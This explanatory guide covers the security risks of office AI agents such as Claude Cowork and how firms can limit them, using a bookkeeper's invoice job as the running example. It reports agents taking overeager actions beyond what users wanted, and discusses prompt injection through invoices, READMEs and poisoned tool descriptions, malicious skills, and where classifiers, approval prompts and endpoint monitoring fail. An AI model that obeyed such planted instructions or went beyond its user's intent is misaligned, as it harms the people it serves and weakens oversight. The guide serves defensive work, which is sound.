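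Everyone in a channel gets the same access through Claude. A member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access to it. This resembles a confused deputy, except that an administrator has agreed to it in advance. If the bookkeeper's firm connected its finance channel to payroll, a temporary assistant in the channel could ask Claude for everyone's salary. Administrators can prevent this by giving each channel only what its least privileged member may see, though Claude then becomes less useful to the others. Anthropic also plans an optional check that both the channel's access and the requesting user's permissions allow an action.

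The setup also fails if the service account is a person's account. Anthropic's article says that shared channels use no personal credentials, but the security firm Tenable reports that connectors such as Google Drive reuse the credential of the administrator who connected them. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* recommends dedicated accounts with obvious names, which would solve the problem. It adds that repository permissions accumulate, so a broad grant for the whole organisation also applies in channels the administrator meant to restrict.

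A channel member can let Claude use her connectors for a task she gives it. Anthropic runs that work with her permissions and records it under her name. Claude is supposed to treat other people's posts in the thread as information, not instructions, but this depends on the model's judgement, as other defences against injection do.

Microsoft has built service accounts for agents into Entra, its login and directory system. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, every agent that a user builds in Copilot Studio, a tool for making custom agents, gets its own identity, and Entra records the user as its sponsor. An agent can also have a linked user account with its own mailbox. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* states that this account can't have a password and disappears when someone deletes the parent agent.

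Microsoft bars agent identities from powerful roles such as Global Administrator and describes the roles they can hold as lower privileged. But its June 2026 list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which cover a whole company's mail and shared documents, so a firm still has to choose a narrow role itself. Credential theft is another concern because agents made from the same template, called a blueprint, depend on the blueprint's login credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains those credentials may affect every agent made from the blueprint.

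| Arrangement | Least privilege | Attribution | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's full rights | The agent can reach nearly everything the user can | Actions may look like the user's own | Disabling the account also stops the user's work |
| Narrower token | The firm can limit access to one service or task | The token can identify both user and agent | The firm can cancel the token and keep the user's login |
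| Service account | Access can be narrow, but everyone who may ask shares it | Actions are clearly the agent's, but the log may not show who asked | Disabling one account stops the agent for everyone who uses it |

Anthropic's engineers expect that agents may eventually combine their own identity with the user's permissions. For the invoice job, a narrow token suits an agent that only the bookkeeper directs. But if suppliers can send invoices to a separate address, an agent with its own mailbox would be better, because it would never need to read her mail.

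### Why hidden credentials do not prevent misuse

Claude Tag is designed to use credentials without revealing them to the model. The agent's code runs in a sandbox that contains none of the connectors' keys. When the code requests data from an outside service, the request goes to a program called Agent Proxy, which checks it against the administrator's rules. If the rules allow the request, Agent Proxy takes the key from a separate store, attaches it and sends the request on.

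An attacker who controls the agent therefore can't copy the key and use it from another computer after the session ends. But the attacker can still make the agent send requests. Agent Proxy will attach the key to any that the rules allow, and the service will receive them as valid requests.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes an optional integration with the password manager 1Password that can sign Claude in to a website without showing it the password. Once signed in, though, the agent can use the account. Hiding credentials limits how long an attacker can use an account and from where, but a firm has to restrict the agent's actions to limit what the attacker can do with the account.

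### Read and write permissions in a mail connector

Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can set each connector tool to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked, and users can't override the choice, as Harmonic Security explains. Enterprise plans can add stricter settings for particular roles. A mail connector for the bookkeeper's job might look like this:

| Tool | Type | Setting | Reason |
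|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read messages | Read | Always allow | The job needs it, although messages may carry hidden instructions |
| Save a draft | Write | Needs approval | The message stays in her mailbox until she sends it |
| Send a message | Write | Blocked | Data could leave before anyone notices |
| Delete a message | Write | Blocked | The job never needs it |

With these settings, an injection can still put false figures or a wrong recipient in the draft, so she has to check both before sending it. Read access is also risky because a mailbox often contains password-reset links and confidential attachments.

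When Cowork approves actions automatically, it normally screens each one first. It skips this screening for connector tools that the user has set to Always allow, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A tool that sends messages could therefore run without a check by either a person or a classifier. Harmonic reports that, by default, Team and Enterprise plans turn off the option to save Always allow, and that Cowork then asks again about write tools in each task.

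Connector permissions can protect less than an administrator intends. Enterprise roles created before Anthropic introduced role-based connector permissions started with every connector on Always allow, whereas new roles start with Needs approval. Cowork also relies partly on labels from the connector's developer to recognise read-only and destructive tools. Harmonic found that most custom connectors lack these labels, so an administrator can't assume that Cowork will recognise a custom connector's destructive tools.

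### Live sessions in the browser

Pluto Security considers browser automation Cowork's highest-risk capability because it exposes the agent to the open web and gives it access to the user's logged-in accounts. After the bookkeeper signs in to a site, her browser stores a cookie, a piece of data that the site accepts in place of her password. Claude in Chrome works in that browser, outside the sandbox. Text on one page could therefore lead the agent to act in her accounts on other sites.

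A browser is also harder to restrict than a connector because webmail puts reading and sending on the same page. Blocking the connector's send tool achieves little if the agent can still send email through the browser.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude asks before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information, even on a site the user always allows. It prohibits purchases and permanent deletions altogether. Neither list includes sending an ordinary message. The guide also prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web content, but that rule works only if the model recognises the instructions.

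Pluto bases its ranking on what the agent can reach, so Anthropic's low attack rates in browser tests don't refute it. But the ranking dates from Cowork's research preview. A firm that has since enabled screen control should consider it at least as dangerous as browser access, because it lets the agent use desktop applications as well as websites.

Cowork's built-in browser can reduce the agent's access to the user's accounts because it starts without the user's logins. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests using it to collect invoices from a vendor portal. A bookkeeper could sign in to only that portal in the built-in browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* similarly distinguishes its built-in browser from a separate extension that gives the agent access to the user's existing Chrome sessions.

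This protection disappears if she imports all her cookies. Anthropic's launch post says the import leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user adds them, but its help page says the import selects every site by default. Users therefore need to check the list before confirming. The browser also remembers logins in later sessions. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn off cookie import, but users can still sign in to sites by hand.

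### Site lists and current defaults

A blocklist, which permits every site not on it, can keep the agent out of the firm's bank and payroll system, but nobody can list every page where an attacker might plant instructions. An allowlist, which limits the agent to named sites, keeps out most unfamiliar pages, though a permitted site may still show text written by strangers. For the invoice job, an allowlist of the two supplier portals is better, since the agent needs no other sites.

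In its instructions for administrators, Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. The same lists now cover Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser, and a blocked site stays blocked regardless of other settings. If a user manually opens a blocked page in the built-in browser, the page loads but Claude's tools don't work on it.

The defaults have become more permissive since Pluto wrote its guide. Pluto reported that Claude in Chrome was off by default on Enterprise plans. Harmonic reports that on 10 September 2026 both browsers were turned on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not already disabled them. Anthropic's current instructions confirm the new default for the extension, except for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's HIPAA settings (HIPAA is the US health-privacy law). Both browsers are also on by default on Team plans.

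The list of sites that Anthropic blocks for everyone has shrunk too. Pluto's guide listed financial services, banking and cryptocurrency sites as blocked. Anthropic now blocks only adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and Claude asks before opening financial sites. Harmonic advises organisations to block financial sites themselves, along with health portals, payroll systems, password managers and cloud service control panels. An administrator who used Pluto's guide to set up the browser should recheck both the on/off setting and the blocklist.

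### Shared artifacts

Shared artifacts can create a confused deputy even without a hidden instruction, because they use the viewer's access to connectors. This protects the creator, since colleagues who open her page can't use it to read her mail. But it also lets the creator decide what the page does with the viewer's access.

The junior employee could make his page that queries a director's mailbox look like a sales dashboard, so that the director approves the mail connection expecting sales figures. He learns nothing if the page only shows her the results, but if it can also post them to a channel or save them in a shared file, he can read her mail without having access to her mailbox.

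Harmonic's Controlled posture keeps artifacts on but turns off their connectors and external sharing. The director could still read a dashboard with fixed figures, but the page could not search her mail. A firm that needs live data could instead give such pages a service account that can read only the sales database, so they could not reach the creator's or the viewer's mailbox.

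## Plugins, skills, MCP servers and extensions

Most plugins, skills and MCP servers come from strangers, whereas shared artifacts come from colleagues. Once a firm installs one of these add-ons, the agent can use it in every later task. Anthropic's engineers warn that any of them may run hostile code or feed hostile text to the model, and an add-on that is safe in one respect can be dangerous in the other.

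### What a code review misses

Firms already have ways to check code. Version pinning keeps an add-on at one release until someone approves an update. A digital signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. In a source review, someone reads the code to look for anything harmful. All of these checks examine files that exist before the agent uses them.

Much of the text an add-on delivers doesn't exist yet when the add-on is reviewed. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that has passed its malware checks. When the agent opens a project, the connector loads the README, the document that introduces the project. If an attacker has put instructions in the README, they enter the model's session record, even though the connector has done only what the reviewer approved. A carefully audited invoice reader would likewise pass on the dishonest supplier's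 hidden sentence.

Reviewers can check in advance some of the text an agent will read, including a skill's instructions and the descriptions of when to use each of an MCP server's tools. Attackers can hide instructions in these descriptions, a technique called tool poisoning, so reviewers should read the descriptions and skill files as well as the program code. With text that arrives during a task, the firm can only scan it as it comes in and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

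### Local and remote tools

A firm can read a local tool's code and pin its version, but a remote tool runs on someone else's server, and its operator can change it after the firm has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating any other remote tool as untrusted and trying it first on fake data, in a setting where a malicious tool could do little damage.

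Servers often change after approval. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. About 41% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. In 4.2% of cases, the server's remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these changes are probably innocent, such as a clearer description or a new hosting company, so the figures don't measure attacks. They also exclude changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

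The agent's software may not detect such a change either. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. The catalogue recommends storing a hash of each approved definition (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) and asking the user for approval again if the hash no longer matches.

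Pluto Security prefers local servers, arguing that a firm controls a local server's process but has to trust a remote third party not to return malicious content. The point about control is sound, but the one about content is weaker. A local server that reads Slack messages returns the same text from strangers as a remote one, and Pluto itself advises treating the results of all MCP tools as untrusted.

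The main argument against local servers is how much they can reach. In Cowork they run outside the sandbox with the user's rights, so a hostile or badly written one can open any file the bookkeeper can. For example, Pluto's researchers found a flaw in an MCP server for Confluence, a document-sharing product, that let an attacker write files where they didn't belong and could let them run code. A remote server can't reach her laptop directly. It gets only what the agent sends it and whatever is in the account she connects.

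Local tools can also change after review. Some load part of their code from the internet each time they start, so pinning the version doesn't fix all the code they run. Someone with access to the computer could also alter the files.

A local server is therefore the better choice for a firm that has someone to read the code and pin its version, especially when the data is already on the computer. A firm without a reviewer gives the server wide access for little benefit. The bookkeeper's mail is already on a provider's servers, so a remote connector from the vendor's directory, with sending blocked, is probably safer than an unreviewed local MCP server for mail. A remote service would need copies of the invoices on her laptop, and Cowork's own file tools can already read them without an add-on.

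### Project settings that took effect too early

A project folder can also contain hostile settings for Claude Code, even if the user installs no add-on. In the flaws that Anthropic fixed, these settings took effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

Two of these flaws are in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities run by the non-profit MITRE. CVE-2025-59536 affected Claude Code versions before 1.0.111. According to MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), code in a project could run before the user accepted the trust prompt. CVE-2026-21852 affected versions before 2.0.65 and could send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker before the user confirmed trust, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026). The first flaw scored 8.7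 out of 10 for severity and the second scored 5.3. Both required the user to open an untrusted project, and CISA's notes on the two records listed no known exploitation at publication.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security firm Check Point, describe in *Caught in the Hook* how they found both flaws and how Anthropic fixed them. Claude Code now starts no MCP server until the user approves it, even if the project's settings mark it as already approved. It also sends nothing over the network until the user accepts the trust prompt. The first fix took 19 days from their report, and the second took two months. The score of 5.3 may understate the second flaw's severity, because they found that a stolen key could open a whole team's stored files.

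The same researchers had earlier reported a problem with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. In their test, the user accepted a trust prompt that didn't mention that hooks would then run without confirmation. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which protects only users who understand it, whereas postponing the settings protects every user. Harmonic Security and Pluto both link hooks to CVE-2025-59536, although Donenfeld and Vanunu tie that CVE to MCP servers and list the hooks problem under a separate advisory.

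Both CVE records list only Claude Code as affected, but the consent problem also applies to office agents because Cowork plugins can contain hooks too. If the bookkeeper installs a plugin described as sorting invoices, she has agreed to that description and probably doesn't know that the plugin includes commands. Someone who can read those commands should approve plugins for her. Only the vendor can make sure that the software processes nothing before the user agrees, so the firm should install updates promptly. When the firm compares products, it can also ask which files in a connected folder the agent treats as settings and when the agent reads them.

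### Snyk's audit of public skills

Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw. In February 2026, publishing required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk (2026), a security firm that sells scanning tools. Snyk examined all 3,984 skills that had ever been on ClawHub and the 100 most used skills listed on another site, skills.sh.

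Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) checked skills using a scanner that combined fixed rules with language models, which judged each skill's text and code. They then reviewed some of the flagged skills by hand.

| What the scanner flagged | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
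| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Fetching of third-party content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Reliance on remote code or instructions | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |

On ClawHub, 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical finding, meaning one in any of the first three rows. The researchers confirmed 76 skills (about 1.9%) as malicious, and eight of these were still available at publication. They didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so there may have been more. They also counted copies under different names or authors separately, which raises the number.

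Snyk's headline for the announcement, which cites "1467 malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills, makes the problem look much worse than the technical report does. In the report, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue of any severity, including careless handling of passwords. The scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

Nearly all the confirmed malicious skills combined hostile code with hostile text, so a reviewer needs to examine both. A skill can also change after review, as the last row of the table shows. One skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, included instructions to check the site regularly and replace the skill's files whenever a new version appeared, so the site's operator could have given new instructions to every agent that used it. Pinning the original file wouldn't have helped unless it also stopped the agent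 from fetching the replacement.

ClawHub's rates describe an open registry during a malware campaign, so they don't apply to Anthropic's connector directory or to a firm's own collection of plugins. An earlier audit, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills collected from other marketplaces in December 2025. The audit left out skills whose source had already disappeared, which may have included many of the worst.

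### How reliable skill scanners are

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills. The confirmed skills came from those the scanner had already flagged, so the 90–100% figure doesn't account for malicious skills the scanner missed.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the results of three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. Two people with software-security experience then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst had flagged 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, and the reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, not just malware.

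Scanners disagree on other marketplaces too. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, and all five agreed on a malicious verdict for only 33. Some disagreement is reasonable because the tools look for different things. But if a firm approves every skill that passes its one scanner, its approvals depend heavily on which scanner it bought.

Popularity is a poor substitute for scanning a skill or MCP server for security problems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with large download counts and warn that attackers can inflate those counts. Kraishan found that an MCP server's number of GitHub stars was a weak indicator of its security.

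### Controls on add-ons and their gaps

Team and Enterprise owners can run a private marketplace of plugins that the firm has chosen. Harmonic explains that they can upload the plugins or have Anthropic copy them from a private GitHub repository. That repository then becomes a target, because one malicious change to its main branch could reach every user. Harmonic recommends requiring signed changes and protecting the main branch. A private marketplace doesn't remove the public ones, and Harmonic found no documented organisation-wide switch in the standard service that stops users from adding their own marketplaces.

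Administrators can pin a plugin to a hash of its contents, so a changed version won't load under the old approval. If they mark a plugin as required but don't pin it, Cowork offers it only as an optional install. They can also hide a plugin from particular groups, but a user in several groups gets the most permissive setting. To block a plugin reliably, administrators have to make it unavailable to the whole organisation.

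An administrator can use device management to install `managed-mcp.json`, a file that controls which MCP servers may load. The related allowlists can identify a server by its name, the command that starts it or its web address. A name gives no protection because users can give any server the name of an approved one. If a server is listed by address and moves to another host, it stops working until someone approves the new address. But the operator can change what the server does at the same address, and the allowlist won't detect it.

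These MCP settings don't apply to the connectors that Claude Desktop loads from the user's Claude account. An administrator who has locked down every MCP server may therefore still have an open mail connector, which only the connector's tool permissions can block.

Since August 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to have Anthropic scan third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them. A failed scan blocks the upload, and not even an administrator can override it. The feature is off by default, and it doesn't check:

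- hooks
- MCP servers, or the skills they supply
- skills and plugins that were already installed
- skills that users create with Claude

A plugin can therefore pass the scan without having its riskiest parts checked. Harmonic advises turning scanning on and also reviewing hook scripts by hand. Skills can also spread inside a firm without review, because any user allowed to share them across the organisation can publish one to its directory.

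The bookkeeper doesn't need a public add-on for the monthly invoices. Her own skill can be a page of text with the account codes and the finance manager's layout, and no hooks, scripts or outside addresses. If Claude drafts it, she should read it before saving it, because the scan won't check it and the draft could contain an instruction from a supplier's invoice.

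## Approval, automatic checks, unattended tasks and logs

A firm reviews a skill or plugin before the agent uses it. During a task, a person or a program can check each action and refuse it. Afterwards, the firm can use logs to reconstruct what the agent did. Only a check before the action can prevent harm. If the bookkeeper's agent emails the payroll file to a supplier, logs can't undo that, but the firm could use good ones to find out what else the agent sent and whether the same thing happened last month.

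### Cowork's three permission modes

In Manual mode, Claude pauses before an action and the user allows or denies it. In Auto mode, a classifier reviews actions and stops any that it judges too risky. Claude then tries a less risky route to the same result or asks the user what to do. In Skip mode, actions run unchecked. Anthropic advises using Skip only when the user completely trusts every action, connector, file and application involved. The new version that combines chat with Cowork offers only Auto and Manual.

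The setting on each connector tool can change what a mode does:

| Tool setting | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs unchecked, unless the connector marks it as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the classifier flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

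The name "Needs approval" is misleading, because only Manual mode guarantees that a person gives the approval. The mail settings suggested earlier for the bookkeeper put "Save a draft" on Needs approval, so in Auto mode the agent would normally save the draft without asking her, though sending would stay blocked.

A firm that wants a person to approve every message can set the sending tool to "Always ask", an option that Anthropic is introducing gradually. The setting covers only that tool, so the agent may be able to do something similar with another one. If the user later chooses "Always allow" for the tool, even in a chat on her phone, that choice replaces "Always ask".

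In Auto mode, Claude Cowork can send a message that no person has seen, unless the user or an administrator has restricted the sending tool. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* promises users that nothing goes out until they have reviewed and approved it, which is broadly true in Manual mode.

Cowork asks before permanently deleting files even in Skip mode, as Harmonic Security confirms. This prompt does not cover screen control or overwriting, so users need to back up important files, as Anthropic recommends.

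Manual is the default mode for Enterprise organisations, except in the Chrome side panel, while Auto is becoming the default on the other paid plans. An update of 22 October 2026 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the change will reach most Claude applications on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the change reaches them. Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can remove Auto from the list of modes, and a firm that relies on human approval should check that setting now.

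### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineers, who say that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each. Anthropic's August article puts the rate at 97%. Backslash Security describes the user as approving 93% of everything "without reading".

The approval rate alone cannot show how well a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose a share *d* of requests is dangerous, and a reviewer approves every harmless request and catches a share *c* of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is then 1 − *dc*. A rate of 93% could come from a perfect reviewer when 7% of requests are dangerous, or from one who misses half the dangerous requests when 14% are. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and someone who reads nothing approves 100%, too small a difference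 to tell them apart.

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous and count how often people refuse them. In a test Anthropic published, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

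Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but the testers with long sessions may instead have been less careful from the start.

The study's testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake could not damage their own files, so they may have cared less than they would at work. They were also judging commands. The bookkeeper would probably be worse at that than the testers, but better at spotting an email addressed to the wrong person. The guides report no comparable test of office workers approving messages or file changes, so the 13.6% is evidence that approval can fail badly, not an estimate for a firm's own staff.

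Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also describe the whole job in ordinary language, which users can judge. The bookkeeper could spot the mistake at once in a plan to "email the summary to all forty suppliers", but she might approve a tool request containing the same forty addresses without noticing it.

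Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue. The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% would turn 60 prompts into about 10. But by the study's figures, people missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not make approval reliable.

Adding human review to the classifier would also have helped little in this test. The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers caught only six of those, so 110, about 10% of the total, would have got past both. Human approval is more useful if a firm reserves it for a few actions that the reviewer understands and has time to read, such as sending mail outside the company.

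### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes probes that scan incoming content and a classifier that evaluates proposed actions. The classifier doesn't check read-only tools or edits inside the programmer's project, because reading changes nothing and programmers can review edits in their version history.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier examines the same information again with more careful reasoning. In both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway its decision towards approval. It also removes the tool results, where an attacker's text would be.

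These details may not apply to Cowork, which differs in three ways. A bookkeeper's folder usually has no version history, so an unreviewed edit is harder to reverse. Anthropic's help page says Auto mode covers connectors, plugins, both browsers and "some Cowork actions", but it is unclear which other actions are covered. And when Cowork uses a browser or the screen, the classifier can receive the latest screenshot, so an attacker's text on the page may reach it, which Claude Code is designed to prevent. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the screenshot, which could show a bank statement the user opened in Auto mode.

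The best-known performance figures are for Claude Code's classifier, which Anthropic tested on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

With only 52 cases, about nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

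In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A programmer who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to overwrite a colleague's changes. The bookkeeper might ask her agent to "sort out the overdue suppliers", which could mean listing them for her to read or sending each one a stern email, and the classifier has to infer which she meant.

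### A worked example with 10,000 actions

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 10 of them (an invented number) are overeager. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier catches about 8 of the 10 and misses about 2. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%).

Of the 48 or so blocked actions, only about one in six is a real problem. An administrator who reads the block reports will mostly see false alarms and may start to skim them, which would be another form of approval fatigue. False alarms are less of a problem for the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

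The same month looks very different under other measured rates:

| Rates used | Overeager actions caught | Overeager actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Outside stress test | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1,978 |

The second stage results in about 800 fewer false alarms and one more missed action a month. That is a sensible trade if the missed action can be reversed, but not if it pays a fraudulent invoice.

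The last row uses rates from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, which summarizes a test with 128 scenarios built from four technical tasks, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the classifier, but even among those that did, it missed 70% of the ones that went too far. A language model assigned most of the labels, with some human verification, and the scenarios were probably far more ambiguous than ordinary work. The result should not replace Anthropic's rate in a forecast, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier fails when consent is unclear.

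Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In a two-week project, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it had not simply learned the examples.

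Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of Auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because people may choose Manual mode for riskier work and because a model graded the sessions.

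Anthropic's engineers say that Auto mode, which relies on the classifier, is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Willison objects to relying on any AI-based protection as the main defence, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. The classifier and the sandbox can be used together, but where both are available, his preference has stronger support because blocking a network address doesn't require judging intent.

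For most office work, the realistic alternatives to Auto are inattentive approval or no approval at all, and Auto is better than both. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The bookkeeper could use Auto while the agent reads invoices and fills in the spreadsheet, as long as the sending tool is blocked or set to Always ask.

### Scheduled tasks

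Anthropic tells users to watch for patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned, rather than try to check every command. It also tells them to stop the task if something looks wrong. Users can't do either when a scheduled task runs while they are away, for example when a bookkeeper is on holiday.

According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, scheduled tasks run in the cloud, even when the computer is off, and can run as often as once an hour. They can use the same connectors, skills and plugins as any other task, and each has its own approval mode. A task that needs a local folder runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop application is open.

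Choosing a mode is harder for unattended tasks because, in Manual mode, nobody may be there to answer approval requests. If a scheduled task reaches a tool set to "Always ask", it may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The user can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs", but she then approves future actions before anyone knows what the agent will have read. That may be acceptable for a tool that reads a calendar, but if the tool sends mail, an instruction hidden in next month's invoice could lead the agent to send a message without asking her again.

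Claude Code has stricter rules for consent. Anthropic says that when a scheduled prompt starts a task, the saved text counts as the assignment but not as approval for actions during the run. This avoids one of the classifier's known mistakes, treating an old instruction as permission for something new. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud routines have no approval prompts, so a firm has to limit their access before they start.

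Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or do anything else that is hard to undo. The bookkeeper's monthly job goes against at least part of this advice because it ends by emailing the finance manager. The scheduled task should stop at a draft, which she can check and send when she returns. She should also check each run's results and pause the task when she no longer needs it, as Anthropic recommends, because a forgotten task keeps its access.

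Harmonic found no administrator switch for scheduled tasks, no approval process for new ones and no documented limit on their number. A firm therefore needs its own list of scheduled tasks, with an owner for each, or it may not discover an old task until that task does damage.

### Tasks started from a phone

A user can start a task from her phone either in a cloud session or through Dispatch, which runs the work on her computer. In Dispatch, one agent receives the request, divides it into tasks and starts a separate session for each.

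Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that instructions from a phone can cause real actions on a computer, some of them difficult or impossible to undo. Someone who gets hold of the bookkeeper's unlocked phone could reach files that were never on it. The user also sees less of the work, because Dispatch reports the outcome instead of showing every step. Its conversation never resets, so it carries context from earlier jobs into later ones.

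Anthropic explains that when a task needs permission for an action, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, the task continues without that action, which can leave the whole job in a bad state.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to email the month's total to the finance manager and then mark the invoices as reported. She loses her signal before she can approve the email, and the approval request expires. If the agent carries on with the second step, the spreadsheet will show forty invoices as reported even though the manager never received the total. She could prevent this by telling the agent to mark the invoices only after the email has been sent. A firm can apply the same rule to any job whose later steps depend on an approval.

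Anthropic has closed Dispatch to new users and directs them to cloud sessions. Its pages describe the feature as limited to individual plans, but Harmonic reports seeing it on a Team plan on 10 September 2026, with code actions approved automatically by default and no central switch. An administrator should check the firm's desktop applications for Dispatch before leaving it out of the threat model.

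### Why endpoint security software cannot see inside the VM

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack, and can alert a security team during the attack.

EDR software monitors the computer's own operating system, so Cowork's VM appears as a single hypervisor process, whether the code inside is adding up invoices or packing the whole folder for upload. Anthropic's engineers describe this as a risk they had missed. When customers' security teams asked why their software could not see inside the VM, the answer was that the isolation containing the agent also blocks the security software.

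The agent loop, the file tools and any local MCP servers now run outside the VM, so EDR software should still be able to monitor some of their activity. It might record that the Claude application opened the payroll file, but it would not record whether the user's request or a hidden instruction caused this. In a cloud session, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, which the firm's EDR software cannot monitor.

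Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators export event records, but its engineers say this is not the same as live monitoring. A security team used to stopping an attack on a laptop within minutes may learn about one in Cowork only when it next reads the records. The team's firm can compensate by limiting the agent's access more tightly.

### What the three kinds of record contain

Anthropic provides three kinds of records. The Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve transcripts of its members' sessions. Event telemetry reports each action as a separate event, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending telemetry to monitoring systems. The audit log covers administration.

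| Record | Plans | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Enterprise | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text that tools returned | Images, PDFs, the model's reasoning and costs |
| Event telemetry | Team and Enterprise | Which tool ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took and who or what approved it | Prompt text and tool details, unless the firm chooses to capture them |
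| Audit log | Enterprise | Sign-ins and administrative changes | Everything the agent does in Cowork |

If the finance manager receives a wrong total, the transcript is the best place to start, because it may show what the agent read. Telemetry can show how many other sessions used the same connector that day. The audit log can show who turned the connector on.

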